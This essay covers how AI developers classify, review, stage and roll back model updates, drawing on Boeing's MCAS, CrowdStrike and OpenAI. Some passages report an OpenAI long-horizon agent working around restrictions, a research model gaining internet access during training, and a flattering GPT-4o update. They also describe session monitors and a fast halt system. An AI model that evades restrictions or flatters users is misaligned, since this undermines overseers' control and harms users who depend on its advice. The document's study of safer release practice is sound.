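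Boeing's label for MCAS and OpenAI's expectation of a subtle update each described a change by its purpose or apparent size. Such descriptions can mislead people even when they are true. The House Transportation Committee, for example, concedes that calling MCAS an extension of speed trim was technically accurate.

Harmless parts can also become harmful in combination. OpenAI's changes looked good separately, and CrowdStrike's missing input did no damage until a content update required it. JATR found that Boeing had followed the FAA's rule for changed aircraft. The rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects. A developer that rates six small changes as Tier 1 and releases them together still needs to rate the combined release.

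A classification can be wrong because it assumes people still use the model as they used to. OpenAI said that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. A flattering model does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than to someone writing a birthday poem. Reviewers could not have discovered this change in use by examining the update alone.

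Pressure to choose the cheaper review is clearest at Boeing, where a 2013 record contains the warning "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost." In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived potential "undue pressure," and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. CrowdStrike and OpenAI describe a milder problem, too much trust in earlier successes and good test results. Their accounts may be complete, but companies that investigate themselves have little reason to dwell on commercial pressure.

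### Measuring how often ratings are wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer makes 1,000 updates and 50 of them are truly high-consequence. The person or program that sorts them correctly classifies 90 percent of the high-consequence updates and 90 percent of the rest.

| | Sent to heavy review | Sent to light review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high-consequence | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other updates | 95 | 855 | 950 |
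| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

One in ten of the dangerous updates got a light review, even though 855 of the 860 light reviews (99.4 percent) were appropriate. The developer needs to track the share of dangerous updates that get a light review, because the 99.4 percent figure is reassuring even when that share is high. The share is much harder to measure, because the five mistakes are scattered among 860 updates.

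A random audit of 100 of those updates will often find none of them. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (760/860 × 759/859 × 758/858 × 757/857 × 756/856) ≈ 46%

Multiplying the fractions gives the chance that all five mistakes are among the 760 updates that nobody audits. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake, the auditors would need to check about 387 updates, or 45 percent of the total. These figures assume that auditors recognize every mistake they check. If they recognize only 80 percent, the chance of finding at least one in an audit of 100 updates falls to about 39 percent.

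Finding no mistakes in an audit of 100 updates is also weak evidence, because the developer still couldn't rule out more than 20 mistakes among all the updates.

Auditors can find more mistakes by looking first where mistakes are likely. Suppose a quarter of the light pile, or 215 updates, has a warning sign, such as a change to a component that several products share, and four of the five mistakes are in that group. Auditing 100 of those 215 gives a 92 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. But if the auditors look only there, they will miss every dangerous update without a warning sign. Auditing 80 flagged updates and 20 others still gives an 85 percent chance of finding at least one mistake.

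Another method measures the miss rate directly. The developer collects 100 past updates that turned out to be high-consequence and gives their descriptions to someone who doesn't know the outcomes. If that person rates 10 of them too low, the true miss rate is probably between 5 and 18 percent. The descriptions must have been written before release, because later ones could reveal what went wrong, as a description of MCAS written today would.

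Both methods require someone to determine the correct classification by looking at what the update did. An auditor who reads the same release note as the original classifier will tend to repeat any mistake. Comparing the old and new versions' decisions, as in a test for leakage, gives the auditor separate evidence.

### Making wrong ratings less likely

#### Defaulting to the higher tier

A default rule that treats a change's reach as broad until tests show otherwise would have helped most at CrowdStrike. Content that a program reads inside the core of Windows can obviously cause a crash, so the rule would have required strict review whatever the company called the file. The rule also covers code that feeds instructions to a chatbot, as in Grok's July failure.

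The default would have helped less with MCAS, because it applies when people are unsure, and Boeing thought it had an answer, since its pilots had repeated the simulator test. The default should therefore also cover ratings that depend on an untested assumption about people. Boeing's rating depended on pilots reacting immediately, much as the triage assistant's index under the military standard depended on a nurse catching a wrong rating.

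#### Separating the classifier from the release team

JATR recommended that manufacturers have a safety group independent of the designers, with the authority to assess the aircraft impartially and influence its design. Boeing already had about 1,500 employees who represented the FAA, but the company paid and supervised them. A later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG, 2021) found that this structure did not ensure adequate independence. An AI developer that appoints someone to classify changes and lets the product manager decide that person's bonus would have the same problem.

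An independent classifier is also of little use without enough information. The FAA's certification engineers were outside Boeing, but many of them didn't know that MCAS had changed. The classifier needs to see the change itself, the test results and the current list of deployments, as well as the release team's summary.

A second person could briefly recheck every update in the light pile and send any that they classify differently to heavy review. If this person is also right 90 percent of the time and makes separate mistakes from the first, they would catch four or five of the five missed updates and send up about 86 harmless ones. The 860 extra ratings would take 215 hours at 15 minutes each. But if both people rely on a release note that reads "improved tone," the second may catch only one of the five, or none.

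#### Letting any reviewer raise the tier

Several people had doubts before these failures. In December 2015, one of Boeing's FAA representatives asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. The next year, an engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it was not, unless a pilot fought MCAS and ended up with the plane badly out of trim. This happened on both flights. OpenAI's testers had a vaguer worry, but good user ratings outweighed it.

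A simple rule would let any reviewer raise an update's tier by giving a reason, even one as slight as a tester's feeling that the model is off. Lowering the tier would require new evidence and the agreement of someone outside the release team. Under this rule, OpenAI's testers could have obtained more time and a closer look without having to prove that the update was harmful.

These examples probably make the rule look better than it is, because people remember the doubts that came true. To know how useful testers' instincts are, OpenAI would have to count how often testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. Any developer can collect this evidence by recording each request to raise a tier and what the closer review found. Developers can also use the record to spot a reviewer who raises everything.

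#### Giving ratings an expiry date

A rating can expire after a fixed period, such as six months, and sooner if the deployment gains new powers, new kinds of users or a weaker human check. The fixed period helps catch slow changes that no single event would reveal, such as people turning to a chatbot for personal advice. Immediate expiry is better for sudden changes, such as the redesign that more than quadrupled the limit on MCAS's movement.

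When renewing a classification, the classifier should name the assumption most likely to be wrong and test it. For the triage assistant, that might mean measuring again how many planted errors the nurses catch. Repeating the assessment isn't enough if the assumptions stay the same, as they did when Boeing repeated its own.

A record of safe updates should also stop counting as evidence when a new update uses a part of the system that the earlier ones didn't. CrowdStrike trusted the July update partly because four earlier ones had worked, but none of those had used the 21st input.

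The rules for classifying changes can become outdated. The inspector general recommended updating the FAA's changed-product rule to better handle new technology in old designs, and the inspector general's website still lists that recommendation as open.

### The cost of rating too many changes as dangerous

All of these remedies except random audits send more updates to heavy review, which may waste reviewers' limited attention. In the example above, 95 of the 140 heavy reviews were already unnecessary. Reviewers who find nothing wrong week after week may start to skim.

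A stricter default can add so much work that reviewers find fewer serious faults overall. Suppose it sends them 49 of the 50 high-consequence updates instead of 45, but also 228 harmless ones instead of 95, raising their caseload from 140 to 277. Assume for simplicity that every high-consequence update contains one serious fault. If reviewers previously found 80 percent of the faults in the updates they received, they caught 36. If the heavier load reduces that rate to 60 percent, they catch only about 29. The stricter default helps only if they still find at least 74 percent.

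A developer shouldn't adopt a stricter default without either hiring more reviewers or finding a quick way to correct ratings that are too high. One way could be a short first stage in which a reviewer compares old and new decisions in the critical groups to check only whether the higher tier is right. Suppose this stage clears 180 of the 228 harmless updates and wrongly clears 2 of the 49 dangerous ones. That leaves 95 full reviews, fewer than the original 140, and 47 of them are of dangerous updates. In this invented example, over-classification does less damage because it can be reversed quickly. The first stage must use fresh evidence, because relying on the release team's description would restore the original mistakes.

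The objection is strongest when a delay would cause harm. OpenAI's late-night change to the system prompt affected a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so a strict default would have placed it in the top tier and left the flattering model running during the review. The shorter review for urgent fixes to a pinned model would suit such repairs too. Emergency approvals could last only a few days, and someone outside the release team could check afterwards whether there was really an emergency, so that teams don't use the shorter review to avoid a fuller one.

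## Releasing in stages and weighing the cost of review

An update can be in the right review tier, pass its review and still fail in use, because reviewers test only for the problems they think of. In a staged release, the developer gives the update to successively larger groups and decides at each step whether to continue or stop, which limits how many people such a failure reaches. Staged release can't replace review before release, because somebody usually has to use a faulty version before its faults show up.

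A typical sequence looks like this, with illustrative group sizes:

| Step | Who gets the new version | What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody | Changed decisions in each critical group, with experts grading a sample | The changes exceed a limit set in the review |
| Staff use | A few dozen employees, or nurses working through past cases | Failures that nobody predicted, and how often staff overrule the model | A serious failure that nobody can explain |
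| Small share | 1% of users, then 10% | Harm, complaints and reversed decisions, compared with people still on the old version | The gap exceeds a margin set in advance, or the monitoring breaks |
| Everyone | All users except a small comparison group | The same, plus outcomes that take months to appear | The same |

In shadow running, the new version receives copies of real requests and writes its answers to a log, while users see only the old version's answers. A week of this at the hospital would cover about 1,000 urgent patients and show whose ratings would have changed, at no risk to them. It would not show whether nurses still catch mistakes, because no nurse sees the new explanations. Shadow running also works poorly beyond the first reply. If the new refund agent asks for a receipt where the old one paid at once, nobody knows what the customer would have said next.

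OpenAI has a similar method called deployment simulation. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement and looks for misbehavior. It uses the results to forecast how often each kind of misbehavior will occur, and can check the forecast against real traffic after release. In tests with GPT-5 models, the forecasts got the trend in errors right 92 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

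The method has limits that matter for high-stakes uses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes tool use as the hardest case to simulate, because a faithful replay may have to rebuild files and accounts as they were at the time. The paper reports that the method clearly outperformed other forecasts for misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A rise in missed urgent patients from 3 to 4 percent would be smaller than that. The method also can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). In a product that handles a billion messages a day (an illustrative number), a behavior that occurs once in a million messages would be too rare for the simulation to measure but would occur 1,000 times a day.

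Once real users have the new version, the developer needs a group that stays on the old one during the same weeks. Otherwise a flu outbreak could look like a fault in the update, or hide one. A hospital should switch whole wards instead of individual patients, because a nurse who sees both versions can't tell what a missing caveat means. This weakens the statistics, since patients on one ward share nurses and tend to have similar outcomes.

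### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI follows the same logic in the reviews it described in November 2026, which take place before staff use and again before outside release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, because it does not think alignment training alone can prevent harm yet. Once staff use the model, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk, so it first tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying past coding sessions.

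Before releasing a model outside the company, OpenAI runs more safety tests and uses an automated system to attack its most advanced models. Outside testers also test the most capable models, and OpenAI looks again at the monitoring alerts from staff use.

A release review is only useful if it sometimes holds a model back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site about OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony that gives a little evidence of this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, testified that the committee had formally requested a delay of models twice. It would help to know how many releases the committee let through without a delay.

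In a case that OpenAI reported in July, the staff stage revealed behavior that existing evaluations had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees had limited, monitored access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model was more persistent than earlier models and sometimes worked around restrictions where they would have stopped. Some of its steps looked acceptable one at a time but not as a sequence.

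OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole session, then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. The size of the improvement is unclear because the account gives no failure rates and a replayed session doesn't always go wrong in the same way.

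OpenAI's employees were well placed to notice an agent that ignored instructions on technical work. They would be much less likely to notice a triage assistant that underestimated the seriousness of chest pain, so the staff stage for that product has to involve nurses.

### Stopping and rolling back

Deciding to stop a model can take much longer than stopping it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking 3 minutes later, but the work continued for another 2.5 hours. OpenAI's central control system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In a deployed product, that speed would help only if someone on duty had the authority to give the order and a written rule for when to give it.

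Rolling back means restoring the whole earlier configuration, not just the weights. This can be slow. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Teams should rehearse a rollback before each release, because the old version may no longer work with a new tool or a changed patient record.

Restoring the old model doesn't undo what the new one did. If the more direct refund agent wrongly refused 300 customers' claims, those claims stay refused until someone reopens them. The developer needs a log of which version made each decision, so that the old version or a person can review the new version's decisions.

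Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A small company that makes a writing aid could reasonably do far less monitoring.

### How many people a harm reaches before anyone sees it

Suppose an update to a mass-market chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, and 1 in 10 of those harmed makes a report that the developer can connect to the update. These numbers are illustrative. The chance of receiving at least one report is:

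1 − (1 − p × s)^n

Suppose an update harms a share p of users, and a share s of those harms is reported. For a 95 percent chance of at least one report, the developer has to expose about 3/(p × s) users. If p is 1 in 10,000 and s is 1 in 10, that is 300,000 users, and the update will have harmed about 30 of them. A developer that waits for five reports, because single reports are often mistaken, needs about 915,000 users, and the update will have harmed about 92 of them.

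At the 95 percent point, the number of people hurt is n × p, which equals 3/s whatever p is. A rarer harm therefore takes longer to find but hurts about as many people before it is found. Better reporting would reduce that number. If half of those harmed made a report, it would fall from 30 people to 6.

That calculation assumes that every case of the harm can be traced to the update, but most serious harms also happen without it. If 1 user in 10,000 would suffer a harm anyway and the update raises the rate to 1.5 in 10,000, the developer needs about 785,000 users on each version to detect the increase. By then the update has harmed about 39 additional people. If the developer learns of only a tenth of the cases, it needs 7.85 million users on each version, and the update harms about 390 additional people.

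Staging helps even less when harms take time to appear. A developer that expands a release from 1 percent of users to everyone within a week will finish before a harm that takes 30 days to appear can be seen. To detect it in time, the developer would have to hold each stage for more than a month. If it updates the model every two weeks, two more updates will have gone out before the first results arrive, and it will be hard to tell which update caused the harm. Evidence about delayed or irreversible harms has to come mostly from review before release.

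Users like some behaviors that harm them, so these behaviors can look like successes on the usual metrics. The flattering GPT-4o update did well with the users who tried it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in two experiments with 1,604 people. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A staged release guided by ratings would have expanded the flattering version faster.

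The more direct triage assistant could cause the same trouble. Nurses may well prefer shorter explanations, and their satisfaction could rise while the share of errors they catch falls. So the developer should use a measure that doesn't depend on user ratings, such as how many planted errors nurses catch or how a clinician grades a random sample of conversations. Keeping a small group on the old version for several months would also help detect slow effects, though people in that group would miss any improvements.

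### Urgent fixes

When a deployed version is already hurting people, delaying a fix hurts more of them. Suppose the triage update harms 20 patients a week and the full review of a fix takes two weeks. Waiting for that review would harm 40 more patients, even if the review never made a mistake. With a one-day check, about three would be harmed before the fix was released. If there is a 10 percent chance that the check passes a bad fix, and a bad fix harms 100 patients before anyone notices, that adds 10 patients on average, for a total of about 13 instead of 40.

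But if the hospital can restore the old version within the hour, or stop the harm with a restriction, the new fix is no longer urgent and can go through the normal review. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of restriction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a capability or feature, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. Switching off the triage assistant's dose suggestions would be a feature restriction, and its effects are far easier to predict than a retrained model's behavior.

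Restrictions can also hurt people who depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on restrictions with downstream users in advance and define fallback options. In one of their scenarios, a company lowers usage limits for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. They wrote with catastrophic risks in mind, and their methods don't work for models that anyone can download, because those methods require the developer to control access.

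A new fix should skip the queue only when harm is under way or imminent and neither a rollback nor a restriction would stop it. It should contain nothing except the repair, because a team with a delayed feature will be tempted to add it. Before release, it still needs:

- a test showing that it stops the reported failure
- a replay of stored cases from every critical group
- a second person who did not write it
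- a rollback that someone has tried

The replay is the step most worth protecting when time is short. An instruction never to discuss doses might stop the assistant from making dangerous suggestions, but also from recognizing an overdose. If replaying 300 overdose cases produces no new failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the fix causes failures in fewer than about 1 percent of such cases. A computer can run the cases in minutes, although an expert may need longer to grade the answers that changed.

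An emergency fix should still get the full review after release, by a set deadline. If it has not passed by then, the developer should replace it with a restriction or an older version. CrowdStrike's content updates show why this exception needs a limit. There was a good reason for a fast route, because attacks move quickly, but it had become the normal route. A developer can watch for this by counting its emergency updates. If a quarter of all its updates are urgent, either the ordinary review is too slow or teams are avoiding it.

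### Events that reopen a tier

Some events should trigger a new assessment before the current one expires.

| Event | Example | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The refund agent can now change a customer's bank details | Severity, authority and reversibility |
| New users | The hospital starts using the triage assistant for children | Critical groups, and whether the old test cases still apply |
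| Incident or near miss | A nurse happens to catch a rating that could have killed someone | The assumption that failed, in every deployment that relies on it |
| Growth in use | An assistant approved for 2,000 patients now sees 20,000 | Number of people exposed and expected harm |

Growth is the easiest of these to overlook because nobody has to approve it. The limit in the dosing example allows an average of up to 0.2 dangerous suggestions among 2,000 patients, but up to 2 among 20,000. The approval should therefore state the number of users it was based on, and an automatic alert should go to the reviewer well before the deployment reaches that number.

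Loosening a limit can matter as much as adding a tool. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of requests users can make per hour. This small commercial change makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some people use them for cyberattacks and political destabilization.

A higher consequence class applies to the version already running as well as to the next update. If the refund agent moves from medium to high because it gains permission to change bank details, its last update may have had only a Tier 2 review, but it now needs Tier 3. The retailer could keep that permission switched off until the missing tests are complete.

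### Whether more review reduces failures

Review is expensive. Synopsys' *Coverity Risk Mitigation for DO-178C* estimates that certifying aircraft software typically costs $25 to $100 per line of code, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines, and that scrutiny of the most critical code can double this. Synopsys sells a tool meant to reduce the work, so it has an interest in a high estimate. A price per line also means little for a retrained model, where the main expense is likely to be expert time. The amount of time needed depends heavily on how the test is designed. At five minutes a case, clinicians would need 125 hours to grade all 1,500 urgent cases in the running example but only 2.5 hours to grade the 30 whose ratings changed.

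It is surprisingly hard to tell what spending on review achieves. In their reconstruction of DO-178C, NASA's Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found no stated reason why its objectives should be enough. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015), their report on a 2014 workshop about whether safety software standards work, argues that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data to assess it.

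Aviation software has an excellent safety record, but that record doesn't show how much the standard contributed, because aircraft also have redundant equipment, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations. Comparing failures across levels wouldn't show it either, because the most dangerous software gets the most review. Similarly, the higher death rate among intensive care patients doesn't show that the care is harmful, because those patients were sicker to begin with.

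#### Level A and Level B code

The most direct comparison comes from military aircraft. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reports on avionics code that analysts examined for the UK Ministry of Defence using static analysis, which means studying a program without running it. Some of the code followed DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C. DO-178B required more demanding test coverage at Level A than at Level B, but the analysts found no discernible difference in anomaly rates between the two levels. They also found surprising amounts of dead code, which the program never uses, at both levels.

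The programming language made a much bigger difference. Typical programs in C had an anomaly every 6 to 38 lines, while those in SPARK, a restricted language designed for critical systems, had one every 250 lines.

This finding counts against the idea that each extra level reduces faults, but only to a limited extent. Only about 1 percent of the anomalies had safety implications, so Level A could have removed more of the dangerous ones without visibly changing the total. The article does not give the anomaly rates for each level or the number of programs compared. It also compares only the two strictest levels, which have nearly the same objectives, so it provides no evidence about the step from Level D to Level C, where most of the new work is added.

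German concluded that static analysis should be used alongside testing, because it could find anomalies that even very extensive testing had missed. That lesson probably applies to AI better than the comparison of levels does. After 10,000 automated test cases, another 10,000 of the same kind may reveal less than an afternoon spent watching nurses use the new version. Static analysis was also cheap by aerospace standards, with an independent analysis after the code was finished costing on average less than 0.4 percent of an aircraft's development budget.

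#### Approval boards

Ordinary software companies have far more changes to study. DORA, a research program on how teams deliver software, looked at approval by a senior manager or a board outside the team. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that such approval hurt delivery performance, and that researchers found no evidence that more formal external review was linked to fewer failed changes. The results come from surveys between 2014 and 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

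Surveys like these can show which practices occur together, but not whether one causes another. Octopus Deploy mentions that companies sometimes set up a board after a run of failures. If so, boards would be more common in companies that already had trouble, and a board could appear ineffective even if it reduced failures.

High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a study in which the UK's financial regulator examined about a million changes. Boards approved more than 90 percent of the major changes, and some firms rejected none during 2019. A low rejection rate could mean that teams prepare well because they expect scrutiny, but a board that rejects nothing all year would need to show that its questions improve the changes.

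Forrester's *The New Change Management* offers the best support for tiering. In its survey, effective change management was strongly correlated with less downtime, while sending every change to a board had no correlation with downtime or failure rates. This fits the view that review helps when companies concentrate it on risky changes, though the evidence is again only correlational.

For AI, these findings mainly weaken the case for sign-offs by people who bring no new evidence. They are much less relevant to tests on urgent patient cases. A failed change in the surveys usually means an outage or a rollback, which engineers notice quickly. An update that made nurses less careful without anyone noticing would count as a successful change in the surveys.

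#### Holding back risky code

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) reports that Meta trained models on past code changes to estimate how likely a new change was to cause a severe incident. With Meta's basic statistical model, holding back the riskiest 5 percent of changes would have caught 18.7 percent of the incidents, holding back 10 percent would have caught 27.9 percent, and holding back half would have caught 84.6 percent. Models based on language models would have caught about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many incidents at the 5 and 10 percent thresholds.

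That is much better than chance, since a random 10 percent of changes would contain about 10 percent of the incidents. But the 10 percent of changes that the basic model rates riskiest still leave out 72 percent of the incidents. The results also show only which changes reviewers should examine, and don't measure how often reviewers would find the faults in them.

An AI developer would struggle to copy this soon, because Meta had a long record of severe incidents to learn from and most developers have few recorded incidents caused by behavior changes. Harms that nobody traces to an update never enter the record, so the predictor would mostly learn to detect failures that are already easy to see. It could help choose which light reviews to audit, but it shouldn't be able to lower a change's tier.

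#### Testing the review itself

A developer could get better evidence by randomly assigning borderline updates to lighter or heavier review and counting the serious faults found later. If 4 percent of updates have such a fault after light review and 2 percent after heavy review, the developer would need about 1,140 updates in each group to detect the difference reliably. At 1,000 updates a year, that would take more than two years, and few people would accept random assignment for a triage assistant.

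Planting faults is quicker. The developer prepares updates with known problems, such as a missing heart-attack warning, and submits them to different kinds of review without telling the reviewers. About 80 faults for each kind of review would be enough to distinguish one that finds 80 percent of them from one that finds 60 percent. The faults must never reach real patients. The exercise can cover only problems that somebody has thought of, so past incidents would be a good source of cases.
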